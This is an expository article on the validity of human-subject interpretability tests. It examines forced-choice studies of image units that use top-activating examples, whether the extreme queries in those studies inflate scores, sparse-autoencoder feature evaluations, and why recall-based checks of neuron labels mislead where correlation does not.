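# Validity problems in human-subject tests of interpretability

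## What a human-subject test of interpretability measures

Interpretability research tries to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. It produces explanations, such as pictures, highlighted passages or plain English sentences, that are meant to convey what a model or part of one is doing. In a human-subject test, researchers show these explanations to participants, set them a task and score their answers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Under that definition, explanations eventually have to be tested on people.

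A human-subject test of interpretability uses scores to measure understanding, but people can also answer correctly because they guessed well, already knew the subject, or found the wrong answer implausible. Researchers therefore need to determine how much of any increase in scores comes from better understanding.

### Explaining a unit and explaining a decision

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many layers of simple arithmetic. A unit is a component of the network whose response to an input researchers can measure. It may be a single neuron, a channel (the output of one pattern detector across the whole picture) or a learned direction (a weighted mix of many neurons). A unit's activation is the number that measures how strongly it responds. A channel gives one number for every position in the picture, so *Exemplary Natural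 Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) averages over the positions to get a single activation per picture.

An explanation of a unit in a neural network conveys which inputs activate it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes the hope that a high activation may signal some feature in the input, and that someone who knew the features behind many units could start to piece together how the network works. Researchers often show the top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset that activate the unit most. They may also show a feature visualization, a synthetic image adjusted step by step to make the activation as high as possible. Others write a short description in words, the kind of explanation that *Evaluating Neuron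 Explanations* (2025) examines.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, which concerns the patterns a model has learned in general. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why, and a local explanation might point to income and length of employment. For images, the typical local explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap showing which parts of the picture mattered most to the output.

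Unit explanations are meant to explain more than a single output, but they do so less directly. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) list the assumptions that people tend to make without stating them: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a well-defined part of the network's task, and that the neuron is typical of the network as a whole. A test in which participants predict one unit's activations can test, at best, only the first assumption.

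The two tasks also differ in whether participants can take a shortcut. Someone who has to predict how a model will label a film review can decide whether the review is positive, and will be right whenever the model is. Someone predicting how a unit deep inside a network will respond has no such shortcut. It is also less obvious what they would use that knowledge for.

### One trial from start to finish

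In an invented trial, a researcher picks a unit from the middle of an image classifier and ranks a large collection of photographs by how strongly each one activates it. Nine photographs from the top of the ranking become the reference items, which serve as the explanation. They show a bicycle wheel, a sliced orange, a Ferris wheel, an open umbrella seen from below, a ceiling fan, a dartboard, a spider's web, a sea urchin and a dandelion gone to seed. Two new photographs become the query items, which make up the test. One shows a daisy and also comes from the top of the ranking. The other shows a stretch of wet sand and comes from the bottom.

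The participant sees the nine references at the side of the screen and the two queries in the middle, and must choose the query that also activates the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues explained this to their lay participants without mentioning activations, by calling the references the "favorite images" of a "computer program". The participant thinks something like "things with spokes", clicks on the daisy and reports high confidence. A green frame then appears around the daisy to show that the answer is correct. The next trial uses another unit and eleven new photographs.

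After 40 trials the participant has 34 right, a score of 85%. Because this is a forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of two options, pure guessing would score 50%. Suppose the participant knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and flips a mental coin on the rest. The expected score is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*s* − 1.

When *s* is 0.85, *k* is 0.70, so the participant "knew" the answer on about 28 of the 40 trials and guessed correctly on half of the other 12.

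But "knew" here covers every method of choosing that beats chance, and the 85% doesn't distinguish between these methods. The participant may have chosen the daisy by thinking of spokes, "round things", or "there should be an object in the middle". They may also have ignored the references and chosen it because wet sand seemed an unlikely favourite picture.

The layout above resembles that of the forced-choice studies of image units by Borowski and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues, who call the share of correct answers a unit's "interpretability score". Both teams also show photographs from the bottom of the ranking as a contrast, and add practice trials and easy catch trials, which identify participants who aren't paying attention. In Borowski and colleagues' catch trials, one query is a copy of a reference.

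Almost every part of the trial could have been designed differently, and each change can affect the score. For example, the researcher used the easiest pair of photographs available, one from each end of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues do this on purpose, because they want something like an upper bound on how helpful the explanations can be. Photographs from nearer the middle would make the trial harder.

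Random guessing scores 50 per cent on average, but people who see no references may score higher or lower, so it is useful to run some trials with the queries alone, as Borowski and colleagues do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a stricter comparison. Participants first study examples of a model's inputs and outputs without explanations and make predictions, then study the same examples with explanations and predict again. Only an improvement between the two rounds is evidence that the explanations helped.

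The researcher also chooses the participants, who might be crowd workers, computer science students or people who build such networks professionally, and decides whose answers to exclude. Participants might respond with a click, a confidence level, a rating or a description in their own words. The task may also be something other than prediction.

### Predicting, rating and deciding

In forward simulation, the participant predicts what a model or unit will do on a given input. The daisy trial is a simple version. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the participant reads a new review and predicts the model's label, whether or not that label is right. In counterfactual simulation, the participant predicts how a change to the input would affect the output. For example, the participant sees a review, the model's label and an explanation of that label, then predicts what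 the model will do if "dull" is changed to "slow". In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original description of this task, participants say what would have to change to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal switched to predictions on edited inputs because these are easier to collect in quantity, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses that version for language models.

Small details of procedure can greatly affect what a test measures. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's description of forward simulation, the participant gets an input together with its explanation. Hase and Bansal object that the explanation often reveals the model's output. LIME, for instance, approximates a model around one input with a simple formula, and its explanations include the model's predicted probability. Participants can therefore predict the output by reading that number, without understanding the model. Hase and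 Bansal instead test people on inputs they have not seen explained, or on edited versions of the explained ones. They also balance the items by whether the model got them right, so that participants cannot succeed by working out the true label.

Even in a well-run test, good prediction may not amount to understanding. Hase and Bansal treat it as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the weaker claim that being able to predict is evidence of understanding, but that no single ability captures understanding in full. The weaker claim seems safer, because a sailor with a printed tide table can predict high water months ahead without knowing that the moon is involved.

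Ratings record participants' opinions instead of testing their predictions. Alongside their main task, Borowski and colleagues let participants rate intuitiveness on a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, measure trust by having participants rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. They also have participants rate how mentally demanding it was to understand the AI.

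A rating most directly measures plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can easily have one without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its explanations may be well written, but nothing ties them to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not include human judgements of quality. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The usual checks of faithfulness don't involve human judges. Sun (2026),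 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes one check that involves removing the words an explanation highlights and seeing whether the model's confidence drops.

Forward simulation is less exposed to this objection than ratings are, because predictions can be checked against the model's real output. But it still mixes two things that Baer and colleagues separate, the explanation's correctness (their word for faithfulness) and the user's understanding. Participants may do badly because the explanation doesn't match the model or because they didn't understand it.

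In a decision task, the participant makes the decision and is free to use or ignore the AI's advice and explanation. For example, a doctor looking at a scan has to decide whether the patient is ill, and the AI's answer is only one thing to consider. Buçinca and colleagues, who compared decision tasks with prediction tasks in nutrition experiments, call predicting the AI's output a proxy task because it stands in for the explanation's intended use. They worry that proxy tasks require participants to pay attention to the explanation, while people making a real decision may barely look at it.

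Explanations can improve users' performance on a decision task without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept the correct answers and reject the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, even though the explanations reveal nothing about how the model reached any answer.

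### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use. At the most demanding level, which they call application-grounded, experts work on the real task or a part of it. For example, if the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use them to diagnose patients, and the researchers count errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the result compared with a tough baseline, which is how much explanations from another human would have helped.

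Such experiments are slow and expensive, so much research is done at the human-grounded level, with real people but simplified tasks. These studies can use lay participants, which allows larger samples and lowers costs. The daisy trial and both kinds of simulation are at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include "binary forced choice," by which they mean that people see two explanations and pick the better one. That is closer to a rating than to the daisy trial.

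Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all. A researcher picks some measurable property as a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and optimises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the stand-in, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. (They use the word "proxy" mainly for this level. Buçinca and colleagues use it for simplified tasks that people do, whether those people are experts or not.)

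The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only to the extent that their results carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the levels must inform each other. In 2017 they listed the question of which features a simplified task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one as an open problem.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers in older fields have names for the ways a score can look sound but mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, adopts a standard set of these names.

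Internal validity concerns whether the thing that the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. The guide gives the example of programmers who take the same coding assessment before and after they get access to an AI tool. They may do better the second time because they know the format, and a careless analyst will credit the tool. The same threat applies to any interpretability study in which people predict, see explanations and predict again.

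External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. In another of the guide's examples, researchers measure the effect of AI on short, well-defined coding problems, which differ greatly from the open-ended projects that professional programmers work on for days. The result may be correct for short problems without holding for those projects. Likewise, a score of 85% on photographs from the two ends of a ranking is evidence only about such photographs until researchers test others.

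Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, here understanding. A study can provide strong evidence of cause and effect but lack construct validity, giving what the guide calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's work on personality tests. Their *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) treats a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect to affect test performance. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the investigator has to ask what else might account for the scores.

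Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to defend that interpretation against others. For example, X might instead measure academic aspiration, with ambitious students taking a failed exam harder. Researchers can test this explanation. If it were true, a threat to the students' money should give different results from a threat to their grades. Cronbach and Meehl also imagine finding that X has next to no correlation with vocational aims or social class, which would make it fairly safe to drop the aspiration explanation.

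The click in the daisy trial also has two possible explanations. The participant may understand what activates the unit, or may simply pick the photograph with an object in it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher could replace the wet sand with a photograph of a plain red ball, after checking that the ball barely activates the unit. Both queries would then show something round in the middle of the picture, but only the daisy would have spokes. If similar swaps across all 40 trials lowered the score from 85% to 65%, a good part of the original score probably came from something cruder than understanding what each unit responds to.

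## Test items taken from the extremes of a unit's activation

The daisy and the wet sand in the invented trial came from opposite ends of a ranking of photographs by the unit's activation. In the published experiments, each end is a very small fraction of the photographs, small enough to affect what a score of 80% or 90% is evidence of.

### How researchers choose the query items

Zimmermann and colleagues rank the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set by how strongly each one activates a given unit. To make *t* different trials for that unit, they take the top 9*t* photographs as candidates for the strong references and the next *t* as the strong queries. They split the candidates by rank into nine groups of *t* and give each trial one photograph from each group, which keeps the trials comparable. They repeat the procedure from the bottom of the ranking upwards to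 get the weak references and queries. Each trial then has nine strong references, nine weak references, one strong query and one weak query.

The team prepared its trials with *t* = 20, so the strong references have ranks 1 to 180 and the strong queries have ranks 181 to 200. These 200 photographs are about 0.016% of the 1,280,000 in the dataset, or one in 6,400. The weak references and queries make up an equal share, and participants never see the other 99.97%.

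The few images that activate a unit most strongly can be very uniform. An ImageNet category has up to 1,300 training photographs, so the top 200 could all come from a single category. If a unit responds slightly more to one breed of dog than to anything else, every strong reference and query might show that breed. Participants could then match dog to dog without knowing what it is about the dogs that activates the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a similar problem with natural photographs in general. The top-activating examples for a unit sensitive to feathers would probably show birds, so it would be hard to tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky mattered. A participant who concluded that the unit responds to birds would be wrong but would still get nearly every trial right. A photograph of feathers without a bird, such as one of a burst pillow, would expose the mistake,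 but only if it appeared as a query.

Borowski and colleagues used a similar procedure on ImageNet's smaller validation set of 50,000 photographs. They meant to use the top 200 for each unit, or 0.4%, but a bug in their code reduced this to 110, and the strong query always came from ranks 91 to 110. These 110 are still only the top 0.22%, though that share is about fourteen times as large as the one in the later study. Because the validation set has only 50 photographs per category, the 110 had to come from at least three categories.

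The weak query helps participants too. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the point where the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Their weak queries were therefore photographs that pushed the unit's activation as far below zero as possible, rather than ones that had little effect on it. The network's next step removes much of this contrast, but participants can still see it. A few said they worked by exclusion, using the weak references to recognise the weak query and then choosing the other one. This is a legitimate way to solve the task, but participants can succeed this way without any idea of what activates the unit.

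### The laboratory experiments

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. In Experiment I, ten people familiar with this type of network answered trials on 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time (± 2 percentage points) with natural photographs as references and 82% of the time (± 4) with feature visualizations. The margins are two standard errors, and guessing would score 50%. Under the simple guessing model from the daisy trial, participants "knew" the answer on 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations.

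Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and used 80 units. The researchers varied how many references people saw and whether weak references appeared alongside the strong ones. When participants saw one strong reference, they scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was a feature visualization. When they saw nine strong and nine weak references, the layout used in Experiment I, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with feature visualizations.

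The result for photographs barely changed between the two experiments, while the result for feature visualizations fell by ten points under the same layout. The experiments used different participants and a different mix of units, so it is hard to say what caused the drop. The ranking of photographs above feature visualizations looks reliable, but the 82% figure does not look reliable.

Borowski and colleagues chose extreme queries to get an upper bound. They warn that the result may not hold for less extreme queries, which they propose testing next.

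An upper bound is most informative when people fail. If participants couldn't pick the right photograph even from opposite ends of the ranking, we could conclude without a harder test that the explanation was useless. If they succeed, the explanation has passed only the easiest test. The design is also reasonable for comparing two kinds of explanation, since both are tested with the same type of query. One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right ones. That seems correct, but it would support testing on ordinary photographs as much as on those that produce extreme activations.

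Borowski and colleagues found that feature visualizations almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as the selected photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. Participants who studied the normal feature visualizations therefore had to extrapolate from activations larger than any photograph in the dataset produces.

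When Borowski and colleagues looked through individual units, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image", for reasons unclear to them. If specialists can't see how a participant got from the reference images to the answer, a correct answer is weak evidence that the participant understood the unit.

### Hand-picked units and random ones

Articles about feature visualization tend to illustrate the method with attractive examples, so the units they show may not be typical. Experiment I included a test of this. Of its 45 units, 36 were chosen at random and nine were hand-picked because they looked interpretable. Most of the nine came from a gallery that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Borowski and colleagues chose the units themselves for the two layers where the gallery had no suitable example.

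Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for photographs (*p* = 0.59) or feature visualizations (*p* = 0.18). The researchers concluded that hand-picking is a minor issue. In their appendix, however, they pooled the two kinds of reference, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). They took this to mean that any effect is small.

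The experiment probably could not have shown much either way. Ten participants and nine hand-picked units give 90 answers for each kind of reference. Even if all 90 were independent, an observed score of 82% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. The overall score for photographs was also already 92%, so a typical unit could gain only about 8 points, and a test this easy may hide real differences between units.

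The number of units matters more than the number of answers. The significance tests compared the same ten people's scores on two groups of units, so they assess whether other participants would show the same difference on *these* units. Readers of those articles want to know whether other attractive units would also resemble other random ones, and for that question the sample is nine units. When Zimmermann and colleagues planned their study, they calculated that they would need at least 86 units per model to detect a ten-point difference between two models at a strict significance threshold of 0.01.

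So the laboratory result is consistent with hand-picking having no effect or a moderate one. It also applies only to extreme queries. A unit might be chosen for a gallery because its top nine photographs look alike, but that would be little evidence of how it responds to the photograph at rank 10,000.

### When the queries are less extreme

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger version of the test online, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image models. Each unit in the main comparison had 30 usable responses. When the references were photographs and the queries came from the extremes of a unit's activation, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and they did no better on newer or larger models. By the guessing formula, 80% correct corresponds to knowing the answer on about 60% of trials.

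They then repeated the experiment with harder queries on two of the models. One was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the other was a version of the same network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The references still came from the very top and bottom of the ranking, but the queries now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations (medium difficulty), the 95th (hard) or the 85th (very hard). The weak queries apparently became less extreme too, since the paper's plot of activations marks the 5th and 15th percentiles as well as the 95th and 85th.

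Performance dropped sharply from the easy test to the medium one. With photographs as references, Zimmermann and colleagues call the drop "drastic", and scores kept falling as the queries became harder. With feature visualizations, participants were already close to chance on the medium test, and the team didn't try anything harder. The paper plots these results but doesn't print the scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the medium test as only slightly more difficult than the easy one. This is true in percentiles, since the query moves by less than one point. But about 12,800 ImageNet photographs lie above the 99th percentile, so the strong query moves more than sixty times further down the ranking, which makes the fall in scores less surprising. The fall is still just as much of a problem for the easy score, because a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly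 than 99% of the others do. Even the very hard test leaves out the middle 70% of photographs, where most of what the network processes would lie.

The team had meant to test the same 80 units at every difficulty level, but because of a selection mistake, only 63 were the same throughout. They plotted the results for those 63 separately and found the same rapid decline.

Crowd workers might simply give up when trials get hard, which would lower scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanations. Some evidence against this being the whole story comes from Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, who replaced the participants with a simple program. The program compares each query with the nine strong references and picks the query that looks most like any one of them. It can't get bored, and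 its accuracy also fell as the queries became less extreme. (Their difficulty test used a different network, and the program agreed only moderately with human choices even where it did best, so this is indirect support.)

Klindt and colleagues found that the same program's accuracy on the easy test was often at ceiling, too high to distinguish well between units. The program only measures how similar two pictures look, which is often enough to answer extreme queries without identifying what a unit responds to. People may use a more sophisticated method, but a high score on the easy test can't establish that they did.

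### Which units hold up

Zimmermann and colleagues compared each unit's score on the easy test with the number of points it lost on the harder tests and found no strong correlation. Units with excellent scores on the easy test did not reliably keep them on the harder ones, so researchers cannot rely on the easy test to screen for units that people understand well.

Scores on the easy test may still have some value for ranking units, because a loss unrelated to the easy score leaves the order of the units partly intact. Suppose that one unit scores 95% on the easy test and another scores 75%, and that each loses about 20 points when the queries get harder. The first unit is still ahead, but its score has fallen to 75%, and the researcher could not have predicted that drop from its easy score.

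The scores are also noisy. With 30 responses, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the units that scored very high on the easy test probably did so by chance. Their scores would be expected to fall on a second test even if it were no harder.

### Whether the harder test is fair

Zimmermann and colleagues consider an objection to their own harder tests. A unit might behave one way at very high activations and another way at moderately high ones. The references, taken from the highest activations, would then show the first behaviour, while the queries would show the second. Participants would fail because the researchers had shown them the wrong references, no matter how well they understood them.

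They reply that if a separate behaviour produced a unit's highest activations, a histogram of its activations should have a small extra peak at the far end. They plotted the distributions for 15 random units, and each had a single peak with a smooth tail. They therefore expect the harder queries to belong to the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

One weakness of this reply is that the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used ResNet-50 and its caption-trained version. A more basic weakness is that a single peak doesn't rule out several concepts. An invented unit shows why. Suppose that 90% of photographs contain nothing the unit responds to, 9% contain cars and 1% contain cats. Within each group the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0 for the irrelevant photographs, 2 for cars and 4 for cats. Added together, the three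 curves give a histogram with one peak, at about 0, and a smooth tail to the right. Nothing in its shape suggests that there are two concepts. But the photographs at different points along the tail are very different:

| Where the photographs come from | Cats | Cars | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.016% (references and easy queries) | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 99th percentile (medium) | 31% | 66% | 3% |
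| 95th percentile (hard) | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| 85th percentile (very hard) | 0% | 18% | 82% |

A participant who sees nine cats and concludes that the unit responds to cats will do very well on the easy test, but two-thirds of the strong queries on the medium test show cars. Such units are plausible. Klindt and colleagues describe neurons that respond to unrelated things and illustrate this with one that fires for both cars and cats.

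So the objection still holds for at least some units, despite the reply, but it is less clear that this makes the harder test unfair. If the test is meant to show whether the participant drew a sensible conclusion from the references, it is unfair, because "cats" was the sensible conclusion. If it is meant to show whether top-activating examples explain the unit, the participant's failure is the correct result, because the references left out most of what the unit responds to and only the harder queries could reveal this. Zimmermann and colleagues take the second view when they conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is relatively limited.

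In the bottom row of the table, however, at the 85th percentile, most of the photographs contain neither cars nor cats, and their activations are above average only because of small accidental differences. A low score there may mean that there was nothing to understand. Researchers who want to test moderate activations need a way to tell a weak response to a real feature from background noise, and a percentile alone doesn't provide one.

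Zimmermann and colleagues defend the common design by saying that their experiment closely mirrors how researchers use these methods in practice. This is a good reason to take the references from the top, where researchers look, but it doesn't justify taking the queries from there, because researchers who have interpreted a unit usually go on to make claims about what it does in general.

### Sparse autoencoders and the rest of the range

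All these results concern individual neurons or channels in older image models. Much recent work instead uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will respond to only one thing. If it does, its weaker activations should mean much the same as its strongest ones, and using extreme test items would do less harm to a test's validity.

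A few researchers now test this with people, though more for text than for images. In the clearest example, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) took 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and divided each feature's activations into ten equal bands from weakest to strongest. In each trial, the rater saw five short texts. Four activated the feature at strengths from the same randomly chosen band, and the fifth, the intruder, did not activate it. The rater had to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

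Average accuracy was 65% across all activation bands and 78% in the strongest band. By the guessing formula, which for five options is *k* = (5*s* − 1)/4, raters knew the answer on an estimated 56% of all trials and 73% of those in the strongest band. A study limited to top-activating examples would have reported only the higher figure. Raters scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They found weaker activations harder to interpret, but their accuracy stayed well above chance and declined less than it did for image units.

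Two things limit the comparison. The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew what such features tend to look like. The four matching texts also all came from one activation band, so the raters never had to apply a conclusion drawn from strong examples to weak ones. Participants in the harder tests on image units failed at that step. A feature could represent "legal contracts" at high activations and "formal writing" at low ones, and raters could still easily tell either set from an intruder.

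Paulo and Belrose tested for such shifts in meaning using a language model as the rater. All five texts activated the feature, but four came from one band of activation strength and the intruder came from another. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should find the intruder at close to the chance rate of 20%. It found the intruder 51% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest band and the intruder from the weakest. When the bands were swapped, it did worse than chance, at about 13%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be simple on-off detectors of a single thing. Their result doesn't settle whether the weak activations reflect a different concept or a vaguer version of the same one, but it gives little support for judging a feature by its top examples.

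*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also tests written descriptions of neurons in image models without relying only on images from the extremes of activation. Crowd workers mark which images contain the thing described, such as a ground beetle, and the researchers estimate how well those marks correlate with the neuron's activations.

Other studies of vision models still rely on the ends of the activation ranking. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts judged whether features were interpretable from the images and image patches that activated them most. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) tests ordinary channels. Its participants match one cluster of 24 images to another, and every cluster comes from the high or low end of a channel's activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a language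 model instead of people to predict which of two images activates a feature more, and it covers 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and model.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by including random photographs in its test. Participants saw five top-activating bird photographs for a feature, with scores showing which parts activated it, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then scored the parts of ten new photographs, five top-activating and five random, as low, medium or high. The average correlation between the 16 participants' scores and the real activations was 0.51 for a feature that responded to branches and 0.63 for one that responded to water. The study tested only these two features, which the researchers had picked from among the most active.

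Random photographs are better test items than a second set of extremes, but a random sample of ten is likely to contain few moderate activations, the range where scores for the older image units fell sharply. A sparse feature is inactive on most inputs by design. Of the 20 test photographs that Chiaburu and colleagues used, six had a true score of zero in every part, and these were presumably among the ten random ones. A participant can get such a photograph right by noticing that it contains no water. A researcher who wants to test moderate activations therefore has to select them on purpose.

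## Labels checked only against the strongest examples

Many researchers summarise a unit with a short label, such as "dogs" or "legal contracts". A person or a language model usually writes the label after looking at the unit's top-activating examples. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, perhaps the most common way to check the label is to show separate raters top-activating examples too and ask whether the label fits them. Neither the writer nor the raters see how the unit responds to anything else.

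### What the raters' approval measures

Imagine a collection of 10,000 images, of which 600 show dogs. A unit activates on the 50 images of golden retrievers and no others. Someone looks at the ten images that activate it most, sees ten dogs and labels the unit "dog". Raters agree that all ten images show dogs, so the label gets a perfect score, even though the unit doesn't respond to 550 of the 600 dog images.

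*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats a label as a prediction of when the unit will activate. For each image *i*, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the unit activates strongly and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the label fits the image and 0 otherwise. Then

recall = Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ

precision = Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ

Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, here 50 out of 50, or 100%. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, here 50 out of 600, or about 8%. (Some researchers use the two names the other way round, because they think of the unit as predicting the concept.)

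If an image doesn't activate the unit, its *a*ᵢ is 0, so it adds nothing to either sum in the recall formula. Ratings of activating images alone are therefore enough to calculate recall, but not precision, which also depends on how many non-activating images fit the label.

Correlation takes every image into account:

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *μ*ₐ)(*c*ᵢ − *μ*꜀) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*꜀)

Here *N* is the number of images, *μ* is a mean and *σ* a standard deviation, and *a*ᵢ can be the unit's exact activation instead of 0 or 1. In the dog example, 0.5% of the images activate the unit, 6% show dogs and 0.5% do both, so

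*r* = (0.005 − 0.005 × 0.06) / √(0.005 × 0.995 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.28.

Suppose also that 10 of the retrievers are puppies and that 4,000 of the images show an animal of some kind. Four possible labels then score as follows:

| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever puppy | 10 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Golden retriever | 50 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
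| Dog | 600 | 100% | 8% | 0.28 |
| Animal | 4,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.09 |

If the correct label is "golden retriever", the broader labels "dog" and "animal" score at least as high on recall, and the narrower label "golden retriever puppy" gets a perfect score on precision. The correct label outscores all of these labels only on correlation.

Labels for real units go wrong in the same way. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automated scoring method that depends mostly on recall still gave a high score to a label covering every instance of "stop".

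Raters who see only the strongest examples can also miss that a label is too narrow. The invented unit in the previous section responded most strongly to cats and less strongly to cars, so the label "cat" would fit nearly all of its top images. Measuring recall over all the activating images, rather than just the top ten, would show that the label leaves out the cars.

### Why random examples add little

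Mixing in random images that don't activate the unit helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers test the "dog" label on 25 of the golden retrievers and 25 random images. They should expect only one or two dogs of other breeds among the random images. With one such dog, the correlation is 0.96 in this sample, although it is 0.28 in the whole collection.

A forced choice has the same problem. Suppose a participant wrongly believes that the unit responds to dogs and has to choose between an image that activates it and a random one that doesn't. The random image also shows a dog only about 5.5% of the time, and even then the participant can guess, so they will be right on about 97% of trials.

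*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports two sanity checks on 18 ways of scoring a label. Both start with a list of the inputs that fit a unit's correct label. In the missing labels test, the researchers removed a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted any fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tests weren't demanding.

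The table gives the share of units for which the score fell, averaged over eight settings with image and language models:

| Score | Missing labels test | Extra labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC (telling activating inputs from others) | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |

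Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, the closely related cosine similarity, and three that combine precision with recall. AUC is the score most similar to the forced-choice tests that Zimmermann and colleagues ran.

The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, because real labels may not go wrong at random. Someone who writes "dog" for a golden retriever unit adds 550 images of other dogs, not arbitrary ones. The results were almost the same.

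They traced most of the failures to units that rarely activate. When a unit activated on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except recall could detect the extra labels. For rarer units, AUC and several other scores barely changed, because even the broadened label fits almost none of the inputs on which the unit is inactive. Many units, especially sparse autoencoder features, activate rarely.

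A score can pass both tests and still be poor, but a further experiment also favoured correlation. The researchers paired units whose function they already knew with correct and incorrect labels. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing outscored every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67. Most of the units came from the final layers of networks, and units deeper inside may behave differently.

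Labels look much weaker when researchers check them against the whole range of inputs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (since retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image models. The average correlation was 0.12 for the worst method and 0.19 for the best, although raters' mistakes probably lowered these figures. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that two methods based on large language models did worse partly because they looked only at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote labels that were too specific.

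### Four collections of text, several meanings

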